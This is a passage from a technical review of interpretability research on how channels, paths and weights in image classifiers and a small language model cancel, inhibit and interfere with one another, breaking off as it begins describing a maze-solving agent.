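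Shah and colleagues set a filter's weights to zero, but in ResNet-50 a batch normalisation step follows each filter and can turn that zero into another constant. The channel then carries no information about the image, but it may still be active. They stress that ablation shifts the activations away from their usual values rather than truly removing a component from the computation. Their scores predict the effect of that shift.

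None of these experiments retrained the network after removing channels, so they measure how much a particular trained network relies on a channel, not whether the task requires it. Bau and colleagues note that work on compressing networks has shown that retraining can restore overall accuracy after many units are removed.

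## Contributions measured across whole datasets

Removing a channel shows how a network performs without it, but the removal changes little if the channel has several large effects that offset one another. Three studies published in 2026 leave the network intact and measure signed effects, which they pool over many inputs. All three found that effects cancel, one among the positions of a single channel, another among the routes through a single neuron, and the third among the channels of a single layer.

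### One number per channel and image

Melander and colleagues ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through ResNet-50. For each image, they took the network's highest logit as the target and used Integrated Gradients with ten steps to measure the contribution of every position in every channel. They then summed the contributions within each channel to get one signed number per channel for each image. These numbers form a table for each of the network's blocks, with a row per channel and a column per image.

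To measure how unevenly the channels share the work, the researchers used the Hoyer sparsity index. For n channels with contributions C_k, it is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_k |C_k| \,\Big/ \sqrt{\sum_k C_k^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

The index is 0 if all contributions are the same size and 1 if only one channel contributes. In every block, it was higher for contributions than for activations, and it rose with depth. So on a typical image, many channels are active but relatively few have much net effect on the top logit, especially in later blocks.

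The index uses each channel's total across positions, so a channel that adds 10 at one position and subtracts 10 at another counts as contributing nothing. Some of the apparent sparsity may therefore result from cancellation. Contributions to the margin between the top two classes were about as sparse as contributions to the top logit.

### Opposing effects inside one channel

Melander and colleagues also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early blocks, the two totals were similar in size, so a channel with large positive contributions usually had large negative ones too. This correlation weakened with depth, and channels in later blocks tended to have mostly positive or mostly negative contributions.

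The researchers suggest that early channels respond to edges and textures, which are similar across neighbouring parts of an image. A channel could remove what those parts have in common by contributing positively in some places and negatively in others. Many cells in the retina similarly respond to light at a point and subtract the light around it.

The architecture probably explains part of the trend. After the last block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over its positions, so every position has the same weight on a given logit. Two positions in one of these channels can have opposite contributions only if one is more active than on the baseline image and the other is less active. Earlier channels don't have this restriction, because later filters can treat their positions differently.

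### Groups of channels that contribute together

The researchers then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute on the same images. They call these groups modes, and the whole method CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. To find the modes, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's list of contributions c from a few patterns:

$$c \approx \sum_m z_m d_m.$$

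Each d_m is a mode, which gives every channel a weight of zero or more. The loading z_m measures how strongly the mode is present for that image. If one mode is (2, 1, 0) and another is (0, 1, 3), an image with a loading of 1 on each has reconstructed contributions of (2, 2, 3). The autoencoder had three times as many modes as channels, but it set any loading below 0.9 to zero, which kept most modes out of any one reconstruction. On average across layers, the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variance.

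The autoencoder received no class labels, yet its modes correlated with ImageNet classes more closely than individual channels did. They also correlated more closely with the classes than modes built from activations did, particularly in the middle of the network.

To test the modes, the researchers found the two that correlated best with the "black widow" class and removed the 2% of channels most prominent in them. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they instead kept only channels chosen this way, the network could recognise black widows and little else. The method also worked for dogs, a group that spans many ImageNet classes. Across classes, removing channels chosen from contribution modes caused damage more specific to the target class than removing channels chosen from activation modes.

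This agrees with the earlier finding by Dhamdhere and colleagues that activation alone hardly predicts the effect of removing a filter. It is weaker evidence that the autoencoder is necessary, because the comparison did not include ranking channels by their average contribution to a class. The researchers also drew their test images from the same 50,000 they used to find the modes, so the effects might be somewhat smaller on new images.

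These modes cannot identify channels that act against a class, because Melander and colleagues built them from positive contributions only. However, the team may have found such channels in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. They treated each entry in the list as a channel and each patch as a position. In the deeper half of the network, they removed the most prominent channels of the activation mode that correlated best with a class. This did more damage to other classes than to the class itself.

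The researchers suggest that these channels carry information about a class while opposing it, much as some inhibitory neurons suppress the feature they detect. If so, their effects are the reverse of what someone who labels channels by their activations would expect. But the measurement shows only that removing the channels reduced accuracy less for that class than for others, which could also happen if the channels supported it weakly and supported other classes strongly. The sign of each channel's contribution to the class logit would be more direct evidence.

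### Contributions of whole paths

A channel's contribution combines the effects of every route from it to the output. Liu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on CODEC, separate these routes with a method they call Complete Path Contribution. A path is a sequence of neurons, one from each layer, that leads from a pixel to the output. For pixel i, neurons j and k in two hidden layers, and output z, the path's contribution is

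$$C_{ijk} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial I_i}\,\frac{dI_i}{dt}\,dt,$$

where t runs from the baseline to the input, as in Integrated Gradients. The product follows a small change along this route alone. Adding up all the paths through a neuron gives its conductance, and adding up all the paths in the network gives the output's difference from its baseline value. Completeness therefore holds at every level, so the amount of cancellation at one level can be compared with the amount at another.

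Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that computes d = a + b − ab. A hidden neuron c multiplies the two inputs, and the output subtracts c from their sum. Input a thus has a direct path to d and another through c. With a baseline of zero, the inputs at step t are ta and tb. Along the path through c, the gradient of d with respect to c is −1, the gradient of c with respect to a is tb, and a changes at the rate a. The contribution is

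$$C_{acd} = \int_0^1 (-1)(tb)(a)\,dt = -\frac{ab}{2}.$$

By symmetry, the path from b through c also contributes −ab/2. The direct paths contribute a and b, so the four contributions add up to a + b − ab. The table gives the values for a = −1 and b = 2, where the output is 3. Removing a path means setting the input to zero on that path only.

| Path | Contribution | Change from removing only this path | Output with only this path |
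|---|---|---|---|
| a directly to d | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| a through c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b through c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b directly to d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The third column is the original output minus the output after removal. The two paths from a cancel exactly, so a has a total contribution of zero, the same as an input that does nothing. Yet removing a entirely would lower the output from 3 to 2. The removal effects add up to 5 instead of 3 because the product disappears when either factor is zero, so it is counted twice. Keeping one path at a time never counts the product. The contribution of each path through c is halfway between its removal effect and its effect when kept alone, which is also its Shapley value. Liu and colleagues note that contributions and Shapley values do not always agree in other networks.

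### An active neuron with little net effect

The researchers found a similar case in a network that classifies MNIST digits. The network was fully connected rather than convolutional, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Neuron 13 in the first layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3. This could be because its effects on later layers were weak, or because they were strong but opposed each other.

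From this neuron, 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths lead through the other two layers to each logit. On images of 3, the positive and negative effects along the paths to the logit for 3 almost cancelled. The positive and negative totals were each similar in size to those for the logits for 8 and 9, on which the neuron had large net effects. Its small net effect on the logit for 3 therefore came mainly from cancellation. Some second-layer neurons passed on strong effects that cancelled, while others passed on only weak ones.

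They had chosen this neuron because its activation was a poor guide to its contribution, so they also tested how common cancellation was. For every first-layer neuron and every combination of digit and logit, they divided the total size of the neuron's positive and negative effects by the size of its net effect. This ratio, the cancellation factor, is 1 if nothing cancels. It was about three times higher when they split a neuron's contribution among complete paths than when they split it among its connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution.

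Some increase is unavoidable, because dividing a number into finer parts can reveal cancellation but never remove it. Suppose one connection has paths that contribute 5 and −3, and another has paths that contribute 2 and −3. The connections contribute 2 and −1, for a net effect of 1 and a factor of 3. The factor for the four paths is 13. In real networks, therefore, only the size of the increase is informative, not its direction.

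The researchers tested these measurements by replacing the signal along chosen paths with its value for a black image and comparing the change in the logit with the paths' contributions. For the 100 strongest paths from neuron 13, the two matched closely, even when the researchers also set many other first-layer neurons to their baseline values. Replacing the signal along all the positive paths together, or all the negative ones, also changed the logit by close to their total contribution, so the opposing effects are real in that sense. Changing the baseline from black to grey, white or an average digit left the positive and negative totals much the same, although the net contribution varied slightly.

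Most networks have far too many paths to list, so Liu and colleagues wrote a search program that builds paths one neuron at a time. For each partial path, the program calculates the most it could contribute once completed. It always extends the one with the highest possible contribution, and stops when no unfinished path could beat those already found. In a 12-layer network with about 10²⁸ paths, it found the 100,000 strongest in 11 minutes on a laptop. Liu and colleagues have not shown that the program works for very wide networks, which would need much more memory.

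They also argue that computation is sparser at the level of paths than of neurons. In a three-layer network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths accounted for half the output, compared with nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. But this network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, whereas 10% of a layer is 13 neurons. A description in terms of paths therefore isn't necessarily shorter.

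### Excitation and inhibition in models of the retina

Researchers have long studied cancellation in the eye. Liu and colleagues give the example of retinal cells that signal a moving object but don't respond to motion caused by the eye's own movements. All motion excites these cells, but inhibition cancels the excitation when the whole scene moves together. An experimenter who recorded only the cells' output during an eye movement would see little sign of the excitation or the inhibition.

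Convolutional networks can model this system because the retina also repeats the same kinds of cells across the visual field. Given a short film clip, the networks predict how often retinal ganglion cells, which send signals to the brain, will fire. An early version in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) had 8 channels in its first layer and 16 in its second, and predicted the cells' responses much better than standard models. Melander and colleagues report that hidden units in later three-layer networks correlate strongly with recordings of real interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells, even though the networks were not trained on those recordings.

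They applied CODEC to such a network with eight channels in each of its first two layers. Their target was surprisal, a measure of how unusual the combined response of the ganglion cells is. A channel could therefore contribute positively by silencing a cell that normally fires, so the sign of its contribution doesn't show whether it excites or inhibits. Different modes drove cells at different times. A cell's instantaneous receptive field, the gradient of its firing rate with respect to the film, shows what the cell is sensitive to at that moment. This field changed with the combination of active modes, from a spot with an opposing surround to stripes or textures.

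Liu and colleagues used a network with 16 channels in each of two hidden layers, trained on recordings of 36 ganglion cells in a mouse. If we add up all positions and treat each pair of channels, one from each layer, as one path, 16 × 16 = 256 paths lead to each cell. For one cell, at a moment when its predicted firing peaked, the sum of three paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the cell's instantaneous receptive field. Correlation compares the shape of the two patterns and ignores their overall strength, so this doesn't mean that three paths produced 95% of the response.

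Paths through the same channel often had opposite signs. The strongest inhibitory paths went through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, and became active just as the excitatory paths peaked. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that inhibition shapes the burst of firing instead of constantly suppressing it. Adding up all the paths through a channel would hide this pattern.

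All 36 cells showed cancellation. The median cancellation factor was 6.2 (range 2.7 to 12.8). A factor of 6.2 means that, for a net output of 1, the paths add 3.6 and subtract 2.6. The paths also tended to act in groups, with four patterns of activity across the 256 paths accounting for a median of 82% of the variation. Cells that fire when light increases shared one main pattern and cells that fire when light decreases shared another, as expected if the patterns reflect what the cells compute.

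A second network trained from another random starting point gave similar results for the cell studied in detail, with a cancellation factor of 3.1 compared with 3.0 in the first network. The findings are therefore robust as descriptions of the model. They are less certain as descriptions of the mouse, because the median correlation between predicted and recorded firing was only 0.42 across the cells, or 0.60 after the researchers corrected for recording noise. For real cells, the findings are best treated as hypotheses, which experimenters could test by silencing particular interneurons.

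### Turning channels into pictures

Shu studied cancellation between channels using pictures made by passing each channel's activations on a photograph backwards through the network and multiplying by the gradients at each step. Without further processing, each picture would show how to change the photograph to increase the sum of the channel's squared activations most rapidly. These raw pictures are very noisy, partly because layers that shrink the grid on the way forward leave gaps on the way back.

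To clean up the pictures, Shu adds a corrector between stages of the network. It subtracts the mean of each grid of numbers, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a scale and offset, which are the only parameters the method learns. Training adjusts them so that the channels' pictures, weighted by how active each channel is, add up to the original photograph.

Shu then combined the same pictures using the final-layer weights for the predicted class, and measured what share of the squared pixel values fell on the bird or pet. In one test of ConvNeXt-Base on bird photographs, the share was 0.425 for the positively weighted channels, 0.425 for the negatively weighted ones, and 0.722 for their signed sum. The animals filled roughly 40% to 55% of the images in the study, so neither group by itself was concentrated much on the bird. Shu found the same general pattern in four convolutional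 networks.

The proposed explanation is that every channel's picture contains a shared view of the scene plus something of its own. If V_i is the picture for channel i, B is the shared view, C_i is how much of it the channel contains, and δ_i is the remainder, the class picture is

$$\sum_i w_i V_i = B\sum_i w_i C_i + \sum_i w_i \delta_i.$$

The shared view disappears if the first sum on the right is close to zero. For example, suppose one channel's picture has a value of 4 on the bird and 3 on the background, and another's has 2 on the bird and 3 on the background. With weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum is 2 on the bird and 0 on the background.

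The pictures have a lot in common. A single shared pattern accounted for 77% of their squared values for birds in ConvNeXt-Base and 96% for pets in ResNet-50, compared with at most 15% and 20% in scrambled controls. After Shu subtracted the average picture from each channel's picture, the figures fell to 13% and 24%, about the same as in the controls, so most of what the channels share is this average picture.

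However, training the correctors could have put some of the shared scene in the pictures. Each training step used only eight randomly chosen channels, which encourages any small group of pictures to resemble the whole photograph. For a bird photograph, the combined picture had a similarity score of only 0.014 with untrained correctors, compared with 0.378 after training. If all the pictures contain the same scene, any weights that are roughly balanced between positive and negative will remove it, whether or not the classifier relies on that subtraction. Repeating the test with the weights shuffled between channels would show how much the result depends on what the classifier learned.

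Shu also tested whether differences between the pictures matter to the classifier. In one photograph of a Birman cat, Shu marked the tail and ranked the channels by the share of their picture that fell on it. Removing channels in this order from every Birman test image reduced the average probability of "Birman" as follows:

| Channels removed | Most tail first | Random order | Least tail first |
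|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

A ranking from a single photograph carried over to other cats, which is good evidence that the pictures contain information about what channels do. This result doesn't directly test cancellation, because the ranking ignores the signs of the weights. The high-ranked channels may also respond to Birman fur in general, and comparing the tail with another part of the cat would help settle whether they do.

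In another experiment, Shu removed 90% of the final channels from ConvNeXt-Base and trained a new linear readout on the rest. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. Choosing the remaining channels at random worked just as well as using a method designed to avoid redundancy, though that method did better when only 2% of the channels remained. Almost any tenth of the channels therefore contained most of the information needed for the task, but a network that keeps its original readout can still depend heavily on a few channels, as the scene classifiers did.

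### How the findings fit together

The two methods based on Integrated Gradients agree, but they are not fully independent evidence because their teams overlap and they use the same mathematics. Shu's results come from a different approach, but they concern pictures instead of contributions that add up to a logit, and the correctors have altered the pictures' sizes.

Still, the findings are compatible. Melander and colleagues found that positive and negative effects within a channel match less closely in deeper layers. In Shu's networks, as in ResNet-50, the readout gives every position in a final channel the same weight, so any subtraction there must happen between channels. Cancellation may therefore shift from within channels to between them in deeper layers, but testing this would require measuring both in the same network. It may also be limited to certain architectures, since in a vision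 transformer, Shu's signed sum was no more concentrated on the animal than both of its parts.

The amount of cancellation also depends on how a network is built. Adding two neurons that contribute 5x and −5x to the output would leave the output unchanged for every input but raise the cancellation factor, so a high factor doesn't mean that the opposing effects are useful. They are useful in the retina because inhibition cancels excitation when the whole scene moves together, but not when an object moves against its background. To find out whether a channel with little net effect has a similar purpose, researchers would need to look for inputs on which its opposing effects don't balance.

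## What weights and feature directions show about inhibition and shared channels

Opposing effects inside a network can be part of what it has learned to do, or side effects that training never removed. One way to investigate is to read the weights that produce them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Zoom In* for InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One channel in its middle layers detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the patch it covers and windows at the top.

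### One input channel with both signs

A filter can enforce this arrangement by using weights of both signs on the same input channel. Suppose a car detector's weights on a wheel channel are 3 at the bottom of the patch, 0 in the middle and −2 at the top. A wheel at the bottom then excites the detector and a wheel at the top inhibits it. The three weights sum to only 1, which understates the strength of the connection.

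The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also have a mixture of positive and negative input weights. Their input comes mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. An early curve detector connects to a later one with the same orientation through a 5×5 grid of weights, where positive weights trace the shape of the curve and small negative or zero weights surround them. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector at every point along the curve.

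These grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 first combines its channels into a smaller number, applies a ReLU, and then applies the 5×5 filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU, so a weight's sign in the grid may not match its effect on every image.

As a test, the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, using only the algorithm they had read from the network. Its units behaved much like the original curve detectors. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes rebuilding hundreds of neurons over five layers this way. The trained network also has many small weights that the researchers do not understand, but the rebuilt circuit suggests that curve detection can mostly work without them.

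Inhibition can also connect channels that support the same answer. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other before later channels combine them. A channel that detects right-facing heads therefore suppresses other dog detectors, even though both pathways help the network recognise dogs. This inhibition is similar to, but milder than, that of the winner-takes-all filters in some game-playing networks. When researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

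Some channels work mainly through inhibition. The newsletter Dynamically Typed points out that the network's black-and-white detector consists mostly of negative weights from colour features, so it becomes less active as the amount of colour increases.

### Why the most negative images can mislead

Once a unit's total is below zero, its ReLU outputs zero, and lowering the total further changes nothing for the rest of the network. So the images that inhibit a channel most may not help explain it, even if the images that excite it most do.

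Consider a banana detector that must ignore ducks' bills, which are also yellow and curved. Suppose a yellow curve adds 4 to its total, while ducks' eyes and feathers subtract from it:

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | Output | Output without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Duck with its bill showing | 4 | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| Close-up of feathers | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

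The inhibition matters for the duck, whose total is only −1, but not for the close-up, which has by far the lowest total and whose output would be zero anyway. Training also doesn't directly control how far below zero the close-up's total falls, so a ranking of the most negative images could largely reflect arbitrary details of the weights.

Researchers have therefore proposed studying *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They separate each image into the parts that excite the unit and the parts that inhibit it, and make an atlas of the different ways images do both. In the example, a tense image would show a duck, and its bill would be separated from its eyes and feathers.

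If inhibition separates a target from its lookalikes, a channel's strongest inhibitors may seem like channels that should excite it. In CLIP, a network that matches images with text, one hat detector gets its strongest excitation from channels for domes and clothes racks, and its strongest inhibition from channels for sombreros and boots. Someone who had labelled the sombrero channel "hat" would expect it to excite this detector. Earlier channels in CLIP also tend to have roughly balanced positive and negative connections to later ones, so it would be a mistake to call a channel excitatory or inhibitory in general.

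### Channels that respond to unrelated things

These readings of the weights assume that each channel has one role, but many channels are polysemantic. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images made to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which suggests that it is not detecting a single subtle property that cats and cars share.

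A polysemantic channel's separate responses can come from different parts of the network. One of CLIP's final channels responds both to the word "you" and to bloody wounds. The channel before it on the residual connection detects the word, while the last block mainly adds the response to wounds.

Polysemantic channels make weights much harder to interpret. If two connected channels have five meanings each, one weight represents 25 possible relationships, all with the same sign. A negative weight could help with one pair of meanings and harm another. Olah estimated in the same talk that researchers understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with a much larger share understood in the early layers.

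The car detector shows that a network can mix concepts this way even after it has separated them. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car information over several channels that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than keeping a dedicated car channel. Removing one of these channels could therefore affect how the network classifies cars, which would be surprising if we knew only the images that activate the channel most.

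Olah and colleagues call this arrangement *superposition* and suggest that it frees channels for other uses. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can usually distinguish the two even though they share channels.

### Concepts encoded by combinations of channels

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured how often a combination of channels represents a concept better than any single channel does. It used AlexNet and images labelled with 1,189 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours. For 682 of these concepts, the labels also marked which pixels showed the concept.

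Their method first finds, for every channel k, the threshold T_k that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It then learns a weight w_k for each channel and predicts whether the concept is present at position p from

$$M(p) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}[f_k(p) > T_k]\right),$$

where the term in brackets is 1 if the activation is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a result above one half counts as a detection. The researchers scored the predicted outline by its overlap with the true one, much as network dissection does for a single channel. They also trained a version that uses average activations to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in the image.

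On images not used for training, combinations of channels outperformed the best single channel on average. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts when outlining them and for 88.1% when detecting whether they were present. Many exceptions were probably due to too little data. Of the 133 concepts that combinations were worse at detecting, 103 had 20 or fewer positive training examples, so the learned weights could easily overfit.

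The number of channels needed depended on the concept and task. For outlining a concept, performance peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognising whether a concept was present, about 15 channels were nearly enough for scenes, and performance on most other categories levelled off by 50. Fong and Vedaldi also found that AlexNets trained without class labels gained more from combining channels, which suggests that these networks spread each concept across more channels.

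In the first layer, about 15% of channels were each the best choice for outlining at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was inevitable because the layer averaged 10.7 concepts per channel. Concepts that share a channel can also be related. One channel in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which is a sensible feature for recognising all three.

The angle between the learned weights for two concepts measures how similar the weights are. For outlining, the cosine of this angle was 0.81 for "dog" and "cat", where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. The two concepts therefore use the network's channels in similar ways, and changing those channels could affect both.

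Fong and Vedaldi found that channels with larger positive weights usually outlined a concept better on their own. But they set negative weights to zero before measuring this, so we can't use the result to judge how well a channel's performance on its own predicts inhibition. A channel that never overlaps with a concept could still help by marking where the concept is absent.

The experiment shows that the researchers' classifiers could extract information about most concepts from combinations of AlexNet's channels, but AlexNet itself may not use that information. To find out whether it uses a particular combination, we would need to change that combination and measure the output.

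### Three features in two channels

A *feature* here is a direction across channels, meaning a pattern of relative activations. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has channels. A layer with n channels has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more that are nearly perpendicular. When two directions are not perpendicular, reading one picks up some of the other, an unwanted effect called *interference*.

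Suppose two channels must represent dogs, birds and cars. A dog produces activations of (1, 0), a bird produces (0, 1), and a car produces (0.6, 0.8). If two things appear together, their activations add. A later unit needs to detect dogs, using a weight u on the first channel and v on the second. Ideally,

$$u = 1, \qquad v = 0, \qquad 0.6u + 0.8v = 0.$$

These conditions make the unit respond with 1 to a dog and 0 to a bird or car. No pair of weights satisfies all three. With weights of 1 and 0, a car gives a false dog reading of 0.6. We can remove that error by changing the second weight to −0.75, then applying a ReLU:

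| Image contains | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Dog reading, weights 1 and 0 | Dog reading, weights 1 and −0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Dog and bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The second set of weights handles cars perfectly but makes it harder to recognise a dog beside a bird. Channel 2 has a negative weight to subtract the effect of cars from channel 1, not because birds are evidence against dogs. But since the channel responds most strongly to birds, it looks like a bird detector that suppresses dogs.

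If we set channel 2 to zero, the dog reading for the last image rises from 0.25 to 1. The channel would seem harmful on a dataset of dogs with birds, but removing it would cause false dog detections on photographs of cars. If cars are common and dogs rarely appear with birds, training should favour the negative weight even though it occasionally lowers the reading for a real dog.

The example also shows a weakness of tense images. A photograph of a dog and a bird excites the dog unit by 1 and inhibits it by 0.75, just as a duck both excites and inhibits the banana detector. The inhibition corrects a mistake when the image is a duck, but creates one in the photograph, which does contain a dog. These cases can't be told apart from the pattern of excitation and inhibition alone.

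### Looking for the directions

Sparse autoencoders, which Melander and colleagues used to group contributions, can also be used to look for features in activations. In that case, they rebuild all the channels' activations at one position from a few feature directions. In the two-channel example, activations of (0.6, 0.8) could mean one car, or a faint dog and a fairly strong bird. An autoencoder that had learned all three directions would represent these activations as a car, because that takes one feature instead of two. This would be wrong whenever the dog and the bird were actually there.

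Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers. Each autoencoder processed 5 billion activation vectors, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Gorton then compared a learned feature from each layer with the channel most similar to it, using synthetic images and photographs at several levels of activation. Including the lower levels guards against the problem with top images described earlier.

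A feature may also be spread across layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers. An autoencoder trained on one layer could capture only part of such a feature, and removing that part might have less effect than removing the whole feature.

The number of features is partly the researcher's choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how consistently units respond to similar images. Larger autoencoders produced more units with high scores. This makes them useful for separating mixed responses, but there is no natural size at which we can conclude that we have found the network's true features.

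*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Two autoencoders might reconstruct the activations equally well but divide them into different features. A feature's inhibitory effect could then depend on which autoencoder we trained, so after finding a plausible direction we still need to test its effect on the network's output directly.

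### A large weight that only does harm

The most detailed measurements of interference come from a language model, not a convolutional network. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They measured how much each connection between interpretable parts of the model changed the predictions and whether it improved them.

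The model represents each token by 256 numbers. The direct effect of one token on the logit for another is a *virtual weight*, which we compute by multiplying the first token's 256 numbers by the matching output weights for the second and adding up the products. The model's vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has about 16.8 million such pairs, but only about 2.1 million parameters determine their virtual weights. Training cannot adjust each virtual weight separately, so improving one may make another worse.

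Other virtual weights involve positions in the text, attention heads and the model's hidden neurons. Because the neurons can be polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. This gave 331 million virtual weights in total.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" supports "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Contributions from the rest of the model outweigh this connection.

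The researchers call the size of a weight's effect on the predictions its *effectiveness*. For a weight w on the logit of token j, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2 p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where s is the activity of the weight's source, p_j is the probability of token j, and the average runs over the data. This estimates how far the output probabilities would move if we removed the weight. With s = 1, a weight of 4 on a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.000008. A weight of only 1 on a token with a probability of one half has an effectiveness of 0.125.

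*Helpfulness* measures whether the effect is good or bad. It is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. For the same kind of weight,

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[y_j\,s w + \log\left(1 - p_j + p_j e^{-sw}\right)\right],$$

where y_j is 1 if j is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For "IN" and "utions", the first term is always zero. The weight is positive, so the number inside the logarithm is below 1 whenever "IN" is present, and its logarithm is negative. Removing the weight would therefore reduce the loss every time, though usually by a tiny amount. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

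The size of a virtual weight was generally a poor guide to whether it was helpful or harmful, since both kinds occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide. The most effective weights were helpful, and in every family of connections they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample. At moderate effectiveness, however, the two kinds overlapped.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, harmful weights were common, but their combined harm was only about a thirteenth of the combined benefit from helpful weights. Nearly half of the weights were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. For many weights, the average effect was too small to tell confidently whether the weight helped or harmed.

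The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% increased the loss by about 0.01 nats (natural-logarithm units) from the intact model's 3.38, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07. Ranking the weights by size instead gave much worse results.

The remaining 30% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 99 million, many times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of them, roughly the original number of parameters, seriously damaged performance. Interference can explain why some connections look strange, but discarding it did not reveal a small, simple program. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would help more than a better pruning rule.

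### Separating useful inhibition from interference

Some negative weights in the same model make a feature more selective. One feature activates on new lines in blocks of code. Attention excites it about equally on new lines and on other white space. Direct negative weights from the other white-space tokens then raise the excitation needed to activate it, so the feature responds mainly to new lines. These weights are among the most helpful inputs to the feature, but reading them as evidence of what activates it would be misleading.

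We can distinguish this kind of inhibition from interference by removing only that connection and measuring the loss over representative data. If the loss rises, the connection was useful on that data. A fall suggests harmful interference, and no appreciable change suggests that the connection is idle or that something else compensates. Removing the whole source channel is a less precise test because it also removes the channel's other connections.

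The choice of data can change the result. If the data has no photographs of ducks, the banana detector's negative weights will look useless. If dogs with birds are overrepresented, the correction for cars in the two-channel example will look harmful. Turner and colleagues found that individual weights typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and they needed up to a billion tokens to estimate the averages.

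No equivalent of this measurement appears to have been published for a convolutional network. In the nearest results from image classifiers, Shah and colleagues scored whole filters by their effects on margins, and Liu and colleagues measured signed paths to logits but not whether each path reduced the loss.

The final layer of a classifier would be a good place to start. In a network such as ResNet-50, channel k adds w_{c,k} a_k to the logit for class c, where a_k is the channel's pooled activation, so the helpfulness formula applies exactly with a_k in place of s. With 2,048 channels and 1,000 classes, we could test about two million weights without rerunning the network for each one. We might expect less interference than in the language model, because training can adjust each final weight separately. But if a channel responds to both dogs and cars, its single weight for a class still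 applies to both.

Earlier layers would be harder to test, because a connection's effect depends on position and passes through later ReLUs. Researchers would have to remove the connection and run the rest of the network. They could learn more from the test by predicting in advance which images the network should do worse on. Removing the right-facing head detector from InceptionV1 affected images of animals facing right, as its proposed role implied. For an inhibitory weight, researchers would predict which lookalikes should start to cause false positives.

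## Channels in maze-solving and platform-game agents

Researchers can judge a channel in a game-playing network by its effect on the logit for each action and by its effect on the agent's success. The two measures give conflicting results for one channel in the maze agent described at the start, a simulated mouse that looks for cheese.

Its creators trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to make rewarded choices more likely. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner of a randomly generated maze and earns a reward only if it reaches the cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares in the top right corner. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It has no memory of earlier steps, but at each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay still.

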